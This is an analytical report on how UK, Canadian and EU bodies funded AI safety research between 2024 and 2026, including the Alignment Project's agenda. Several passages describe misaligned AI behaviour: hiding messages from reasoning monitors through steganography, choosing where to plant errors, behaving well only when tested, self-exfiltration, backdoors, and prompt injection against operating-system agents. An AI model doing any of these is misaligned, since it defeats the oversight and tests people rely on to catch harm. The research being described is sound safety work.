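Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the programme at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, with up to £8.5 million for grants. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* named Shahar Avin, a researcher from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Christopher Summerfield, one of the Institute's research directors, as the programme's leaders. The plan was to make about 20 exploratory grants and then invite larger bids.

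Applications opened on 15 October, under a new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and closed on 26 November. The first phase was worth £4 million, and the rest of the money would follow "as further phases are launched", according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Kyle presented the grants as a way to build public trust so that the country would adopt AI faster.

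The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers cut these to a shortlist of 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then judged the shortlist on merit and potential impact, and the Institute chose 20, fewer than one in 15 of all applications. The Institute did not publish the panel's ranking, so outsiders can't tell how often the Institute departed from it. The announcement also does not mention the lottery that the Institute had reserved the right to use.

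The winners had 12 months to do their work. Twenty grants at the £200,000 maximum would use the whole £4 million budget for the first phase, but the Institute did not state the individual amounts.

That leaves at least £4.5 million of the original budget. The AI Safety Institute had said in its Q&A for applicants that "identifying promising directions for larger grants in Phase 2" was one of its main tests of success. No second phase appears to have opened. The AI Security Institute's grants page later listed the scheme as closed, with 20 projects under way, and described the scheme's objectives in the past tense.

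The Institute's next programme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, covered some of the same topics and may have used part of the systemic safety money. The remainder of that money can't have funded all of it, because £4 million and £5 million add up to more than £8.5 million. The government also announced it as a separate programme. It is unclear whether the Institute spent the rest of the systemic safety money, or on what.

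### The seven focus areas

When the Institute announced the winners, it grouped their work into seven areas:

- "Making AI decisions safer": improving decision theory so that AI systems make safer and better-aligned choices.
- "Protecting workers in AI-driven industries": the effect of automation on operators' skills, training for union workers, and the risks of AI in local government decisions.
- "Combating misinformation & disinformation": tools for judging whether content is reliable, and research on how synthetic content can worsen unrest in a crisis.
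- "Ensuring AI is safe and effective in high-stakes domains": healthcare, finance, law, education, transport and high-hazard industries.
- "Securing AI infrastructure": secure sharing of models, confidential exchange of data, and agents that interact with operating systems or telecom networks.
- "Protecting individual privacy": AI that works out where a person is from a picture, and AI in wearable devices.
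- "Understanding how AI agents interact": competition or collusion that emerges without any designer intending it.

Nobody applied under these headings, which describe the winning projects. They are therefore weaker evidence of what the Institute wanted than the 15 sample topics. They also mix different kinds of category. Workers are a part of society, disinformation is a harm, and interaction between agents is a technical subject.

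### Sorting the 20 projects by risk

The last three columns of the table below are unofficial, because the Institute did not say which area each project belonged to or sort the projects by cause of harm. The likely area comes from matching each project's title to the Institute's descriptions of the areas. The risk class depends on the cause of the harm that a project addresses, whatever the remedy. The four classes keep their earlier meanings, except that misuse also covers attacks on AI systems, which otherwise fit none of the four, and misalignment also covers unintended collusion between agents. A project that fits several classes goes into the first that fits, in the order misuse, misalignment, malfunction, structural risk. If a title names no harm, the class is based on the description of the likely area.

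| Project | Likely area | Risk class | Close alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of operating-system agents (Oxford) | Infrastructure | Misuse | Malfunction |
| AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents (Alan Turing Institute) | Misinformation | Misuse | Structural |
| AEGIS, a guide for investment strategies (Edinburgh) | High-stakes domains | Malfunction | Structural |
| AI agents in competitive and cooperative games (Edinburgh) | Interacting agents | Misalignment | Structural |
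| Sociotechnical safety in the public sector (Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin) | Workers | Structural | Malfunction |
| Workforce development for cyber-physical systems (King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics) | Workers | Structural | None |
| Investigating and learning from AI safety incidents (Nottingham) | High-stakes domains | Malfunction | Structural |
| BRA(AI)N, on resilience and accountability (East Anglia, Sussex) | High-stakes domains, by elimination | Unclear | Unclear |
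| Work for AI Safety (Queen Mary) | Workers | Structural | None |
| CLIO, oversight of language models in clinics (Newtons Tree) | High-stakes domains | Malfunction | None |
| Agentic AI in judicial decisions (Ulster) | High-stakes domains | Malfunction | Structural |
| C3Infer, confidential AI inference (Imperial) | Infrastructure | Misuse | No class fits |
| SAFEHAZ, AI in high-hazard environments (Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square) | High-stakes domains | Malfunction | None |
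| WearAI, on smart wearables (Glasgow, Edinburgh) | Privacy | Structural | Misuse |
| Trustworthy agents for information veracity (Oxford, McGill, Mila) | Misinformation | Misuse | Malfunction |
| AI and Hard Choices (Oxford) | Safer decisions | Misalignment | Structural |
| Synthetic data in autonomous vehicle development (Coventry) | High-stakes domains | Malfunction | Structural |
| PRIV-LOC, on locating people from images (Southampton, UCL, Queensland University of Technology) | Privacy | Misuse | Structural |
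| Cooperation among AI agents in telecoms (Leeds) | Infrastructure | Misalignment | Structural |
| Cooperative behaviour of generative agents (King's College London) | Interacting agents | Misalignment | Structural |

By this count, six projects concern malfunction, five misuse, four misalignment and four structural risk, with one unclear. High-stakes domains are the largest area, with seven projects if BRA(AI)N belongs there. Education is the only domain on the Institute's list without an obvious project, so BRA(AI)N may cover it, but its title doesn't make this clear.

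The count is uncertain because only four projects clearly fit a single class. Structural risk would have 14 projects if every close case were assigned to it, and two if its own two close cases were assigned elsewhere. The range is this wide because the Institute asked all applicants to work on society's defences, so most projects involve a workplace, service or network as well as a cause of harm. Sorting the projects by remedy would put nearly all of them in one class.

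The Alan Turing Institute's disinformation project is hard to classify as misuse alone. People who spread fabricated content after an attack usually mean to deceive, which is misuse. But the project's title ends with "mitigating the risk of public disorder", and disorder depends on things that no AI developer controls, such as how much people trust the police. If a fake picture of a suspect starts a riot, officials may care less about who made it than about how quickly they can rebut it. The Oxford and McGill project on information veracity is hard to classify for a related reason: a tool for checking content should catch honest mistakes as well as lies.

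The operating-system project, which deals with agents that use a computer on somebody's behalf, is even harder to classify. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* wrongly describes the list of awards as a national strategy, but it quotes the project's leader, Adel Bibi, as saying that such agents send emails, make bank transactions and book travel. Bibi plans to work on "identifying risks and attack surfaces" and towards certifying and defending the agents. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and get the agent to empty an account, which would be misuse in this wider sense. If the agent paid the wrong bill without anyone's interference, that would be a malfunction. If it deleted a user's files because that was the quickest way to tidy a folder, many researchers would call it misalignment. The project's emphasis on attacks and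 defence places it narrowly under misuse.

"AI and Hard Choices" raises a different problem, because it may not have been in scope at all. The roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang lead the project. Chang uses the term "parity" for two options that are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good, such as two very different careers. Hawes says that people already use AI for life-changing decisions with no guarantee that it will help them decide in line with their own values, a problem close to the definition of misalignment. The project proposes to build a better AI adviser, and the Institute described work in this area as "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory". This is hard to distinguish from the model safety work that the guidance had ruled out, so the Institute seems to have relaxed the boundary when it made its final selection.

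Some of the sample topics have no recognisable match among the funded projects. The Institute had invited work on screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new pathogens early, but none of the 20 titles mentions biology. None mentions emergency services, food, water or energy either, although SAFEHAZ might cover energy plants. The government had advertised the grants as a defence against deepfakes and cyberattacks. Two projects deal with false content and a few with the security of AI systems, but no title is about defending hospitals or power stations from AI-assisted hackers. The reason for these gaps is unclear because the about 280 unsuccessful applications are unpublished.

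### From Safety to Security

Kyle renamed the Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, after applications had closed but before the winners were announced. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

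Kyle said in Munich that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better described the priorities that the Institute's staff had "always focused on", and that other programmes in the same department dealt with bias. He also cited the international report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", so the remit still covered misalignment as well as misuse.

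Critics saw a larger change. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure from the original mandate. The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, objected in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, arguing that AI models have security weaknesses of their own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change removed the concerns of civil society from the Institute's scope. The Institute's director, Beaumont (2025), later described more of a shift than Kyle had, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that "we've shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

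The grants give some support to both sides. Bias was a legitimate topic under the old name. The October 2024 guidance (*Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas*, 2024) included the reinforcement of social biases by AI in the emergency services and possible biases in transport systems. The Challenge Fund's priorities did not mention bias. But none of the 20 grant titles is about bias, so the change of name did not end any obvious line of funding. The claim about civil society is too strong for this programme, because under its new name the Institute announced grants for training union workers, protecting privacy and studying AI in local government, and kept societal resilience as a priority in its next fund.

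### The Challenge Fund

That fund opened on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the change of name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* promised £5 million, in grants of up to £200,000. The minimum was £50,000, so the budget could have paid for anything from 25 to 100 projects. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund*, a notice from the Welsh government's advice service for companies, lists the four priorities, and UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology, summarises what the Institute's guide said about each:

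- Safeguards: protection against the misuse of AI.
- Control: the design and evaluation of control protocols.
- Alignment: keeping an AI system's goals and actions in line with human intentions.
- Societal resilience: building resilience into systems and infrastructure.

Most of the earlier programme would fit into the last of these. The areas for workers, misinformation, high-stakes domains and privacy, which probably included 14 of the 20 systemic projects, all concern society's ability to cope with AI. "Making AI decisions safer" is closest to alignment. "Securing AI infrastructure" fits partly under safeguards and partly under societal resilience. The research on agents that compete or collude doesn't clearly fit any category, though an applicant could have presented it as alignment. None of the seven areas corresponds to control.

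The other three priorities mostly concern AI models and the controls around them, much of which the systemic grants had excluded. In this respect, the switch to "security" widened what the Institute would fund. The autumn call had no place for research on training better-aligned models, but by March alignment was a named priority. Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, still used the word "safety", calling alignment and human oversight "key open questions in technical AI safety".

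Of the four risk classes, misuse matches the safeguards priority fairly well, and misalignment matches the alignment priority. Malfunction, the largest class among the systemic projects, has no corresponding priority. The government mentioned failures in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, so an applicant worried about a faulty clinical chatbot would probably have chosen societal resilience. Structural risk also fell under that priority. The Institute did not announce a separate budget for any of the four priorities, and it welcomed proposals outside them.

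Eligibility also changed. The systemic grants accepted businesses but required a project leader in the UK, while the Challenge Fund was open to researchers at universities and non-profit organisations in any country. Newtons Tree, the company behind the CLIO project, would therefore not have qualified to lead a Challenge Fund project. The Institute at first planned to pay only after a project had ended and its final report had been approved, except in some cases where it would pay instalments earlier. Small charities would have struggled to cover their costs until then.

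The AI Security Institute switched to monthly payments after three months and more than a hundred applications. In *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, it also announced a revised list of priority research areas, closer to its own research agenda. People who applied in spring 2025 therefore worked from a different list than those who applied that summer, and any future breakdown of the awards by priority will have to account for this.

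The government had said that the Institute would announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but the Institute's own schedule allowed 28 to 30 weeks, with 12 for shortlisting, typically four to six for a full application written with help from its staff, and 12 for a decision. The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts. On the Institute's schedule, the last applicants would have heard by about the end of February 2026. The notice gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the work, which looks like a placeholder.

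The Institute does not seem to have published a list of winners, although payments may still appear in spending data or answers to parliamentary questions. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell how the Institute divided the £5 million among the four priorities, or whether it spent all of it. Alignment also got its own, much larger fund later in 2025, the Alignment Project.

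## The Alignment Project: one risk divided by academic discipline

The Alignment Project funds research on one class of risk, misalignment, and divides that research by the kind of expert who might do it. The UK AI Security Institute launched the fund on 30 July 2025, two days before the Challenge Fund closed, and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. According to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, each project had to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems" and pursue one of two goals.

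One goal, AI control, is to stop a system from doing something dangerous even if it tries. The other, AI alignment, is to build systems that don't try to do dangerous things. For example, control research might produce a monitor that catches a coding agent trying to copy itself to an outside server, while alignment research might change the agent's training so that it never makes the attempt. The Challenge Fund had treated these as two of its four priorities.

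Neither goal covers a person who uses an obedient model to do harm, but the UK AI Security Institute left the scope flexible. Its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that work on computer security or privacy would count if it was "linked to AI safety and security risks", as would studies of policy and governance that fitted the fund's priorities. On the fund's website, the Institute describes alignment as including AI that "performs reliably in high-stakes environments", which includes some of what the official risk lists call malfunction.

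### Eleven areas

Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, an entry in a database of research funding, lists the fund's areas in the Institute's own order, from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The explanations after the colons are additions:

- Information theory and cryptography: the mathematics of messages and secrets.
- Computational complexity theory: how much computing a problem needs.
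- Economic theory and game theory: how self-interested agents respond to incentives and to one another.
- Probabilistic methods: reasoning under uncertainty.
- Learning theory: the mathematics of what a model picks up from its training data.
- Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.
- Cognitive science: how people perceive, judge and decide.
- Interpretability: reading a model's internal computations.
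- Benchmark design and evaluation: building tests for models.
- Methods for post-training and elicitation: adjusting a model after its main training, and drawing out what it can do.
- Empirical investigations into AI monitoring and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

About six of these are academic disciplines in the usual sense. The other five are specialities within machine learning, so the division is partly by discipline and partly by method.

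### What the Institute asked each field

The UK AI Security Institute asked information theorists and cryptographers to prove what AI systems can and cannot hide. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of trouble. Monitoring fails if the model conceals a message in innocent-looking words, a technique called steganography. This is hard to rule out because a model that can choose among *k* equally good wordings at each of *n* points in a text can hide *n* log₂ *k* bits of information. A hundred choices between two synonyms are enough to encode a 12-letter password. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, the Institute sought limits on such encoding in natural language and proof of how well defences such as paraphrasing work. It also noted that the strongest known steganographic methods need deeper computations than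 a language model performs internally, so a model may be unable to learn them.

Complexity theorists had to work out when a weak overseer can reliably supervise a stronger system. One candidate method is debate, in which two AI agents argue and a human judges which of them gave the more truthful and useful information. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* acknowledges that every existing version falls short. A 2025 version, prover-estimator debate, has a proof that the prover's claims are correct most of the time once neither side can gain by changing its strategy. But the proof requires the estimator to have more computing power than the prover, and it relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. Applicants could try to remove these requirements or prove that they can't be removed.

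They could also study when pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose an AI system offers ten arguments that its design is safe, each twice as likely to appear if the design is safe as if it is not. Ten independent arguments would multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but ten that rest on the same simulation may only double them. An overseer who mistakes the second case for the first will be far too confident that the design is safe.

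The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers the search for incentives that lead strategic AI agents to good outcomes, and preferably keep doing so as the agents become more capable. For instance, two AI reviewers that earn a reward whenever they agree could approve everything, whereas rewarding each for errors the other missed gives them a reason to look for errors. The institute's *Cognitive Science* concerns the people who rate AI output during training. The model is trained on their ratings, so their biases and lapses of attention affect what it learns. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, a model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

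The areas overlap. The Institute listed an open problem about backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model behave differently) in almost the same words under both information theory and complexity theory. The problem of biased human judges appears under both complexity theory and cognitive science. A count of projects by discipline would therefore show which disciplines are working on misalignment, but not which parts of the problem.

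### Why divide by discipline?

The UK AI Security Institute divided the agenda by discipline mainly to recruit people who had never worked on alignment. It wrote in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* that a solution would need experts who "may have never considered this topic before". It suggested that newcomers go straight to the section on their own field instead of reading the whole agenda. A cryptographer, for example, may not know whether "scalable oversight" is relevant to cryptography, but will recognise a question about hidden messages.

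Another reason was that existing alignment researchers had neglected some fields. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says the UK AI Security Institute deliberately chose "areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates".

The emphasis on theory also has a technical rationale. Ordinary learning theory allows a model to fail in a small fraction of cases and treats those failures as random. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that a sufficiently advanced system could choose where to fail. If a model writes a million lines of code, a hundred bad lines scattered at random may be mostly harmless, but they would do much more damage if the model put them all in the code that checks passwords. Average test scores can't distinguish these cases because the error rate is the same, so the Institute wanted mathematical guarantees,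 along with experiments to check that the theory applies to real models.

Some of the agenda reflects who wrote it. The Institute acknowledged that its sections varied in detail because its teams and collaborators had worked more on some subjects, which was also why many of the alignment questions concerned debate and other forms of oversight. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, was the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate. The Institute asked readers not to take the extra detail as a sign of importance and welcomed proposals on unlisted problems, but it is easier to write a proposal on a problem that already has ten numbered subproblems and a reading list.

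### From 800 applications to 60 projects

Universities, non-profit organisations and companies in any country could apply. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, including a statement of up to 500 words about the problem. Each had to choose their proposal's main area, so the Institute should have a breakdown of all applications by area, but it does not seem to have published one. Proposals had to meet all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" (clear, usable outputs) and the team's ability to deliver.

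The UK AI Security Institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its February 2026 announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most 7.5 per cent of applications succeeded, a slightly higher rate than for the systemic safety grants. The successful projects came from only eight countries, the government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

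More than nine in ten rejections happened before the shortlist. Under the published procedure, "Research Sponsors" judged the quality of these early applications. These experts would then spend about three or four weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results, which would mean more than a hundred decisions a day for 800 applications. Sponsors could not sit on the final panel, a sensible protection against favouritism towards proposals they had helped to write. But the panel saw only the 101 shortlisted proposals, so the sponsors' judgment probably shaped the mix of disciplines more than the panel's did.

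### What the fund supported

Scientist AI, one of three projects the Institute described to show the range of the awards, comes from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. One part of the system tracks where information on the web came from and how trustworthy it is, so that the model can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to pick up bad habits from human conversation. Another part proposes hypotheses, and a verifier checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, meaning few aims of its own that could give it a reason to deceive.

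Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides the fund's research focus, and the Institute's complexity agenda cites his work on oversight. The Institute said it would consider conflicts of interest throughout the assessment, but it did not say how it handled this one. There is no sign that Bengio took part in the decision.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism and information design. Mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the result the designer wants. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, it makes sense to bid what the item is worth to you. Information design means choosing who knows what. The researchers will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs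 follow. They will also study "memory design". For example, an auditor could question an AI system, erase its memory of the conversation, and ask again to see whether the answers match. Memory design has no real equivalent for human workers.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Training a large model can lead to many solutions that score about equally well, and with current optimisers it is hard to predict which one will emerge. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, so researchers may be able to calculate which solutions are likely and then shift the odds. The project will test the method at a larger scale and examine whether it can favour a complicated but aligned solution over a simpler misaligned one. The second part matters most for safety but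 is also the least certain, because better control over training doesn't identify which solutions are aligned.

Winners' institutions have described other awards. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Ben Van Roy on how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system and one led by John Duchi on what data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, received two years of funding for five researchers to study "test awareness", a model's ability to detect when it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. The team plans to release benchmarks, probes and methods for reducing the effect.

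Four more projects are Canadian, and Brooks (2026) describes each in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. The table lists all ten projects under the Institute's areas. These assignments are unofficial and based on short descriptions. The Canadian projects may or may not be part of the Institute's total of 60.

| Project | Likely area | Close alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Complexity theory | Probabilistic methods |
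| Mechanism and information design (Yale, MIT) | Economic theory | None |
| Predictable optimisers (Stanford) | Learning theory | None |
| A mathematical model of misalignment (Stanford) | Learning theory | Reinforcement learning |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Stanford) | Post-training | Cognitive science |
| Test awareness (ELLIS Institute) | Benchmarks and evaluation | Interpretability |
| Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of agents (Toronto) | Economic theory | None |
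| Online fine-tuning against resistant behaviours (Alberta) | Post-training | Learning theory |
| Simulated physics data as a benchmark (Toronto) | Learning theory | Benchmarks and evaluation |
| Risks of rare events in language models (Alberta) | Probabilistic methods | Benchmarks and evaluation |

Of the ten projects described here, three are in learning theory, two each in economic theory and post-training, and one each in three other areas. The ten aren't a fair sample, because the Institute picked its three examples for variety and the rest are included because their universities or funders publicised them. The Institute's announcement refers readers to a full list of awardees but gives no totals by area, so these descriptions are not enough to work out how the 60 projects are spread across the disciplines.

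The ten projects show that the list of areas was not closed. The optimiser and simulated-data projects borrow from physics, which has no heading of its own. The limit to misalignment was not strict either, since the Alberta project on rare events includes jailbreaks, which usually involve a user trying to misuse the model. The ELLIS Institute listed six priorities that its work would advance, such as "Model Organisms for Safety Research" (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them), and none of the six shares a name with any of the 11 areas. Researchers who already work on alignment seem to describe their projects by problem, even when the funder sorts them by discipline.

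### Who paid

The fund began with over £15 million. Its founding backers, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, were a mixture of public bodies, charities, investors and companies:

- Public bodies: the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency for ambitious research.
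- Companies: Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in credits for cloud computing.
- Others: the research institute CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

For-profit applicants could receive venture capital in place of a grant, giving up a share of the company in return.

The new fund was large by the standards of alignment research. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, compared with roughly $20 million for the fund. Transformer also noted that ARIA was already spending £59 million on a separate programme, Safeguarded AI.

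In February 2026 the project's total funding rose by £12 million to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase. The other new backers were Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The UK AI Security Institute did not say how much each of them gave.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI companies should fund outside alignment research. It says these companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in theory and other exploratory work. It adds that today's dominant methods might not scale, in which case the world would need people who had already been pursuing different ideas. If every alignment researcher depended on one company's plans, they could all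 make the same mistake. OpenAI gave its money to an existing fund, so the money could support researchers OpenAI would never have hired.

Company funding could influence research meant to be independent of those companies. OpenAI says that its grant does not create a new selection process, "nor influence the existing process", and only increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund can support. This is believable for the first round, because applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced the grant.

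The fund's rules gave its backers a formal way to influence which projects were funded. The Institute told applicants that each funder could review and score proposals "according to their own criteria", whereas the NSF had given its private partners no vote. There is no evidence that any company used this power to block a project, but outsiders cannot check because the Institute has not published the scores or said which funder paid for which project. Restrictions on publishing research results would be decided case by case, depending on the funder.

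Some of the fund's advisers also have ties to companies. Transformer pointed out that one of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists another, Sydney Levine, as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The Institute also tests the models of companies that contribute to its fund. *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), a report in the trade publication Capacity, put the gifts in the context of "questions over digital sovereignty", meaning how far a country depends on foreign technology companies.

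This kind of influence could also work without anyone interfering in a decision. A fund limited to technical work on misalignment suits AI companies fairly well because its results may help them build products that people trust. Research on whether governments should restrict those products would suit them less. But the Institute had fixed the scope before OpenAI and Microsoft joined, and alignment was already a priority in its Challenge Fund, so the choice can be explained without company money.

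### Canada's share and Canada's own categories

Canada contributed through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. When the call opened, CIFAR promised up to C$1 million, reserved for research in Canada (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). The four projects receive C$165,000 each for one year, or C$660,000 in total, and may be extended for a second year. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than the original promise.

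Two of the four deal with failures that ordinary tests miss. Bei Jiang, at the Alberta institute Amii, will adapt statistical tools from other fields that study rare events (Amii, 2026). If a model fails once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 99 per cent chance of finding no failures. Linglong Kong, also at Amii, will study models that learn to cheat or drift from their purpose after release, and whether continual retraining can correct them or they need stronger safeguards. At Toronto, Zhijing Jin will use game theory to seek guarantees for groups of AI agents, and Yonatan Kahn will generate physics data whose true structure is known, so that researchers can check what a model has learned from it.

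Canada's own programme is much broader than the Alignment Project. The government gave CIFAR C$27 million to run it, and CIFAR spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, describes its aims in three groups:

- Sociotechnical challenges, including bias, discrimination and disinformation.
- Cyberattacks, and models that give inaccurate or unreliable information.
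- Malfunctions, such as the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems.

These groups do not match the four classes of harm. Disinformation, usually classed as misuse, is in the same group as bias. Unreliable information is a malfunction in the international report but is grouped with cyberattacks in the Canadian system. Both classify loss of control as a malfunction. A Canadian total for "malfunctions" would therefore include work on loss of control but exclude work on chatbots that invent facts.

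The Canadian programme also divides some of its funding by discipline, but it chose different disciplines. In March 2026, CIFAR awarded over C$1 million to eight projects from the social sciences and humanities. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists all eight. Three study misinformation or political persuasion. Others cover Indigenous control over data, the certification of AI for professional work, and chatbots whose displays of empathy might lead patients to trust them too much. Including the 16 earlier projects, four of them from the Alignment Project, the total is 24.

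The Canadian and British categories sometimes overlap. One of the eight projects, led by Clemens Possnig of the University of Waterloo, uses economic theory to align language models with a whole community's preferences, including how strongly people hold them. It relies on mechanism design, as the Bergemann and Morris project does, and could plausibly have applied to the Alignment Project. Canada classifies it as sociotechnical research, but Britain would probably have classified it as alignment.

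The same term can also refer to different problems. The project on empathy uses "deceptive alignment" in its title to mean artificial warmth that wins people's trust. Amii uses it to mean a model moving away from its original purpose without the user's knowledge. A search of project titles for "alignment" would group the two together.

### The second round

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards from its fund, *The Alignment Project*, in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open that summer, but they did not. By 13 August, the Institute had stated on the fund's home page that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and it seems not to have issued a new call by early December.

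A lack of money may be part of the explanation. In February, the government described the £27 million as "available" and mentioned the second round in the same announcement, which suggested that some of the money was left. According to the later home page, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. If so, the first round used up the whole fund, and a second would have needed new contributions. The Institute had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise their proposals for future rounds, but those applicants now had no date for one.

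## EU research calls and contracts: trustworthy technology and named risks

The European Union paid for AI safety work through research grants and a procurement contract, and their categories have little in common. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, gave grants for "trustworthy", "robust" or "secure" technology. The AI Office, which the European Commission (2026) describes as the team responsible for implementing the AI Act, hired contractors to assess named risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Horizon's officials usually started from a technology they wanted Europe to build and listed safety among the qualities it should have, whereas the Alignment Project had started from one risk and looked for disciplines that could help with it.

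### How the Commission writes a research topic

The Commission publishes Horizon's topics in work programmes that cover a year or two. It sorts them by policy area into "clusters", and within each cluster into "destinations", which are goals such as "open strategic autonomy in digital and emerging enabling technologies". A topic's code includes its cluster, year and call number. For example, HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04 is in the fourth call of 2025 in Cluster 4, which covers digital technology, industry and space.

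A budget table lists each topic's project type, total funding, expected grant size and likely number of grants. The text then sets out "expected outcomes" and a "scope", which describes the research and any conditions. The Commission gives each topic its own budget, whereas the NSF had made all its safety projects compete for one.

The expected outcomes constrain applicants most. The general introduction to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* describes "open topics", in which officials define the outcomes clearly but let applicants choose the methods. Even the most flexible topics fix the result in advance, which favours qualities that engineers can build into a product. A group of companies and universities can promise an image classifier that resists a particular kind of tampering, and the Commission can check whether it does. Promising fewer AI-assisted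 cyberattacks would be much harder, because the number of attacks also depends on criminals, police and other companies' models.

The programme's aims reinforce this pattern. A 2025 draft of the Cluster 4 part, which the European Commission had not yet adopted, starts from three economic goals: closing Europe's innovation gap, combining decarbonisation with competitiveness, and reducing excessive dependence on others. Its introduction mentions AI safety once, in a sentence about European leadership and competitiveness that refers to making AI "safer and more trustworthy" and to tackling misuse. Industry also has some influence, because several of the AI topics belong to a partnership on AI, data and robotics between the Commission and associations of companies and researchers, and projects must set aside time to work with it.

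The usual adjectives also have different meanings. "Robust" mostly refers to malfunction, although a system can also be robust against attackers. "Secure" mostly refers to attacks. "Trustworthy" can include either of these, along with fairness, privacy and obeying the law, but sometimes it adds little meaning. According to EUbusiness' *14 billion funding for Horizon Europe research and innovation*, a €90 million call on AI in science supports "trustworthy AI applications" in fields such as advanced materials, agriculture and healthcare. The money is for the applications, and that description does not distinguish a safety project from any other competent use of AI in a laboratory.

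Under a 2025 topic, *Enhanced Learning Strategies for General Purpose AI*, the European Commission offered €30 million for new general-purpose models with better reasoning, mathematics and long-term planning. Applicants had to focus on at least one of five research areas. One was explainable AI and trustworthy decision-making, which included tracing what caused a model's decision and working out what it would have decided if the facts had been different. The other four were ways of making models learn better, so a project could win €15 million without choosing the safety area.

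Some of the work in those four areas would have counted as safety research at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The Commission listed "confidence level estimation" and adaptation to changing environments as enhanced capabilities, and said that current models often fail to recognise their own limitations. The NSF had called unjustified confidence about unfamiliar data a "silent failure", and had made safe generalisation one of its five notions of safety. Research on medical models that flag their own uncertainty could therefore be classed as safety spending by one funder and as industrial policy by another. Long-term planning is different, because it makes a model more useful but also gives a misaligned model more ways to do damage.

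### Assessing general-purpose AI

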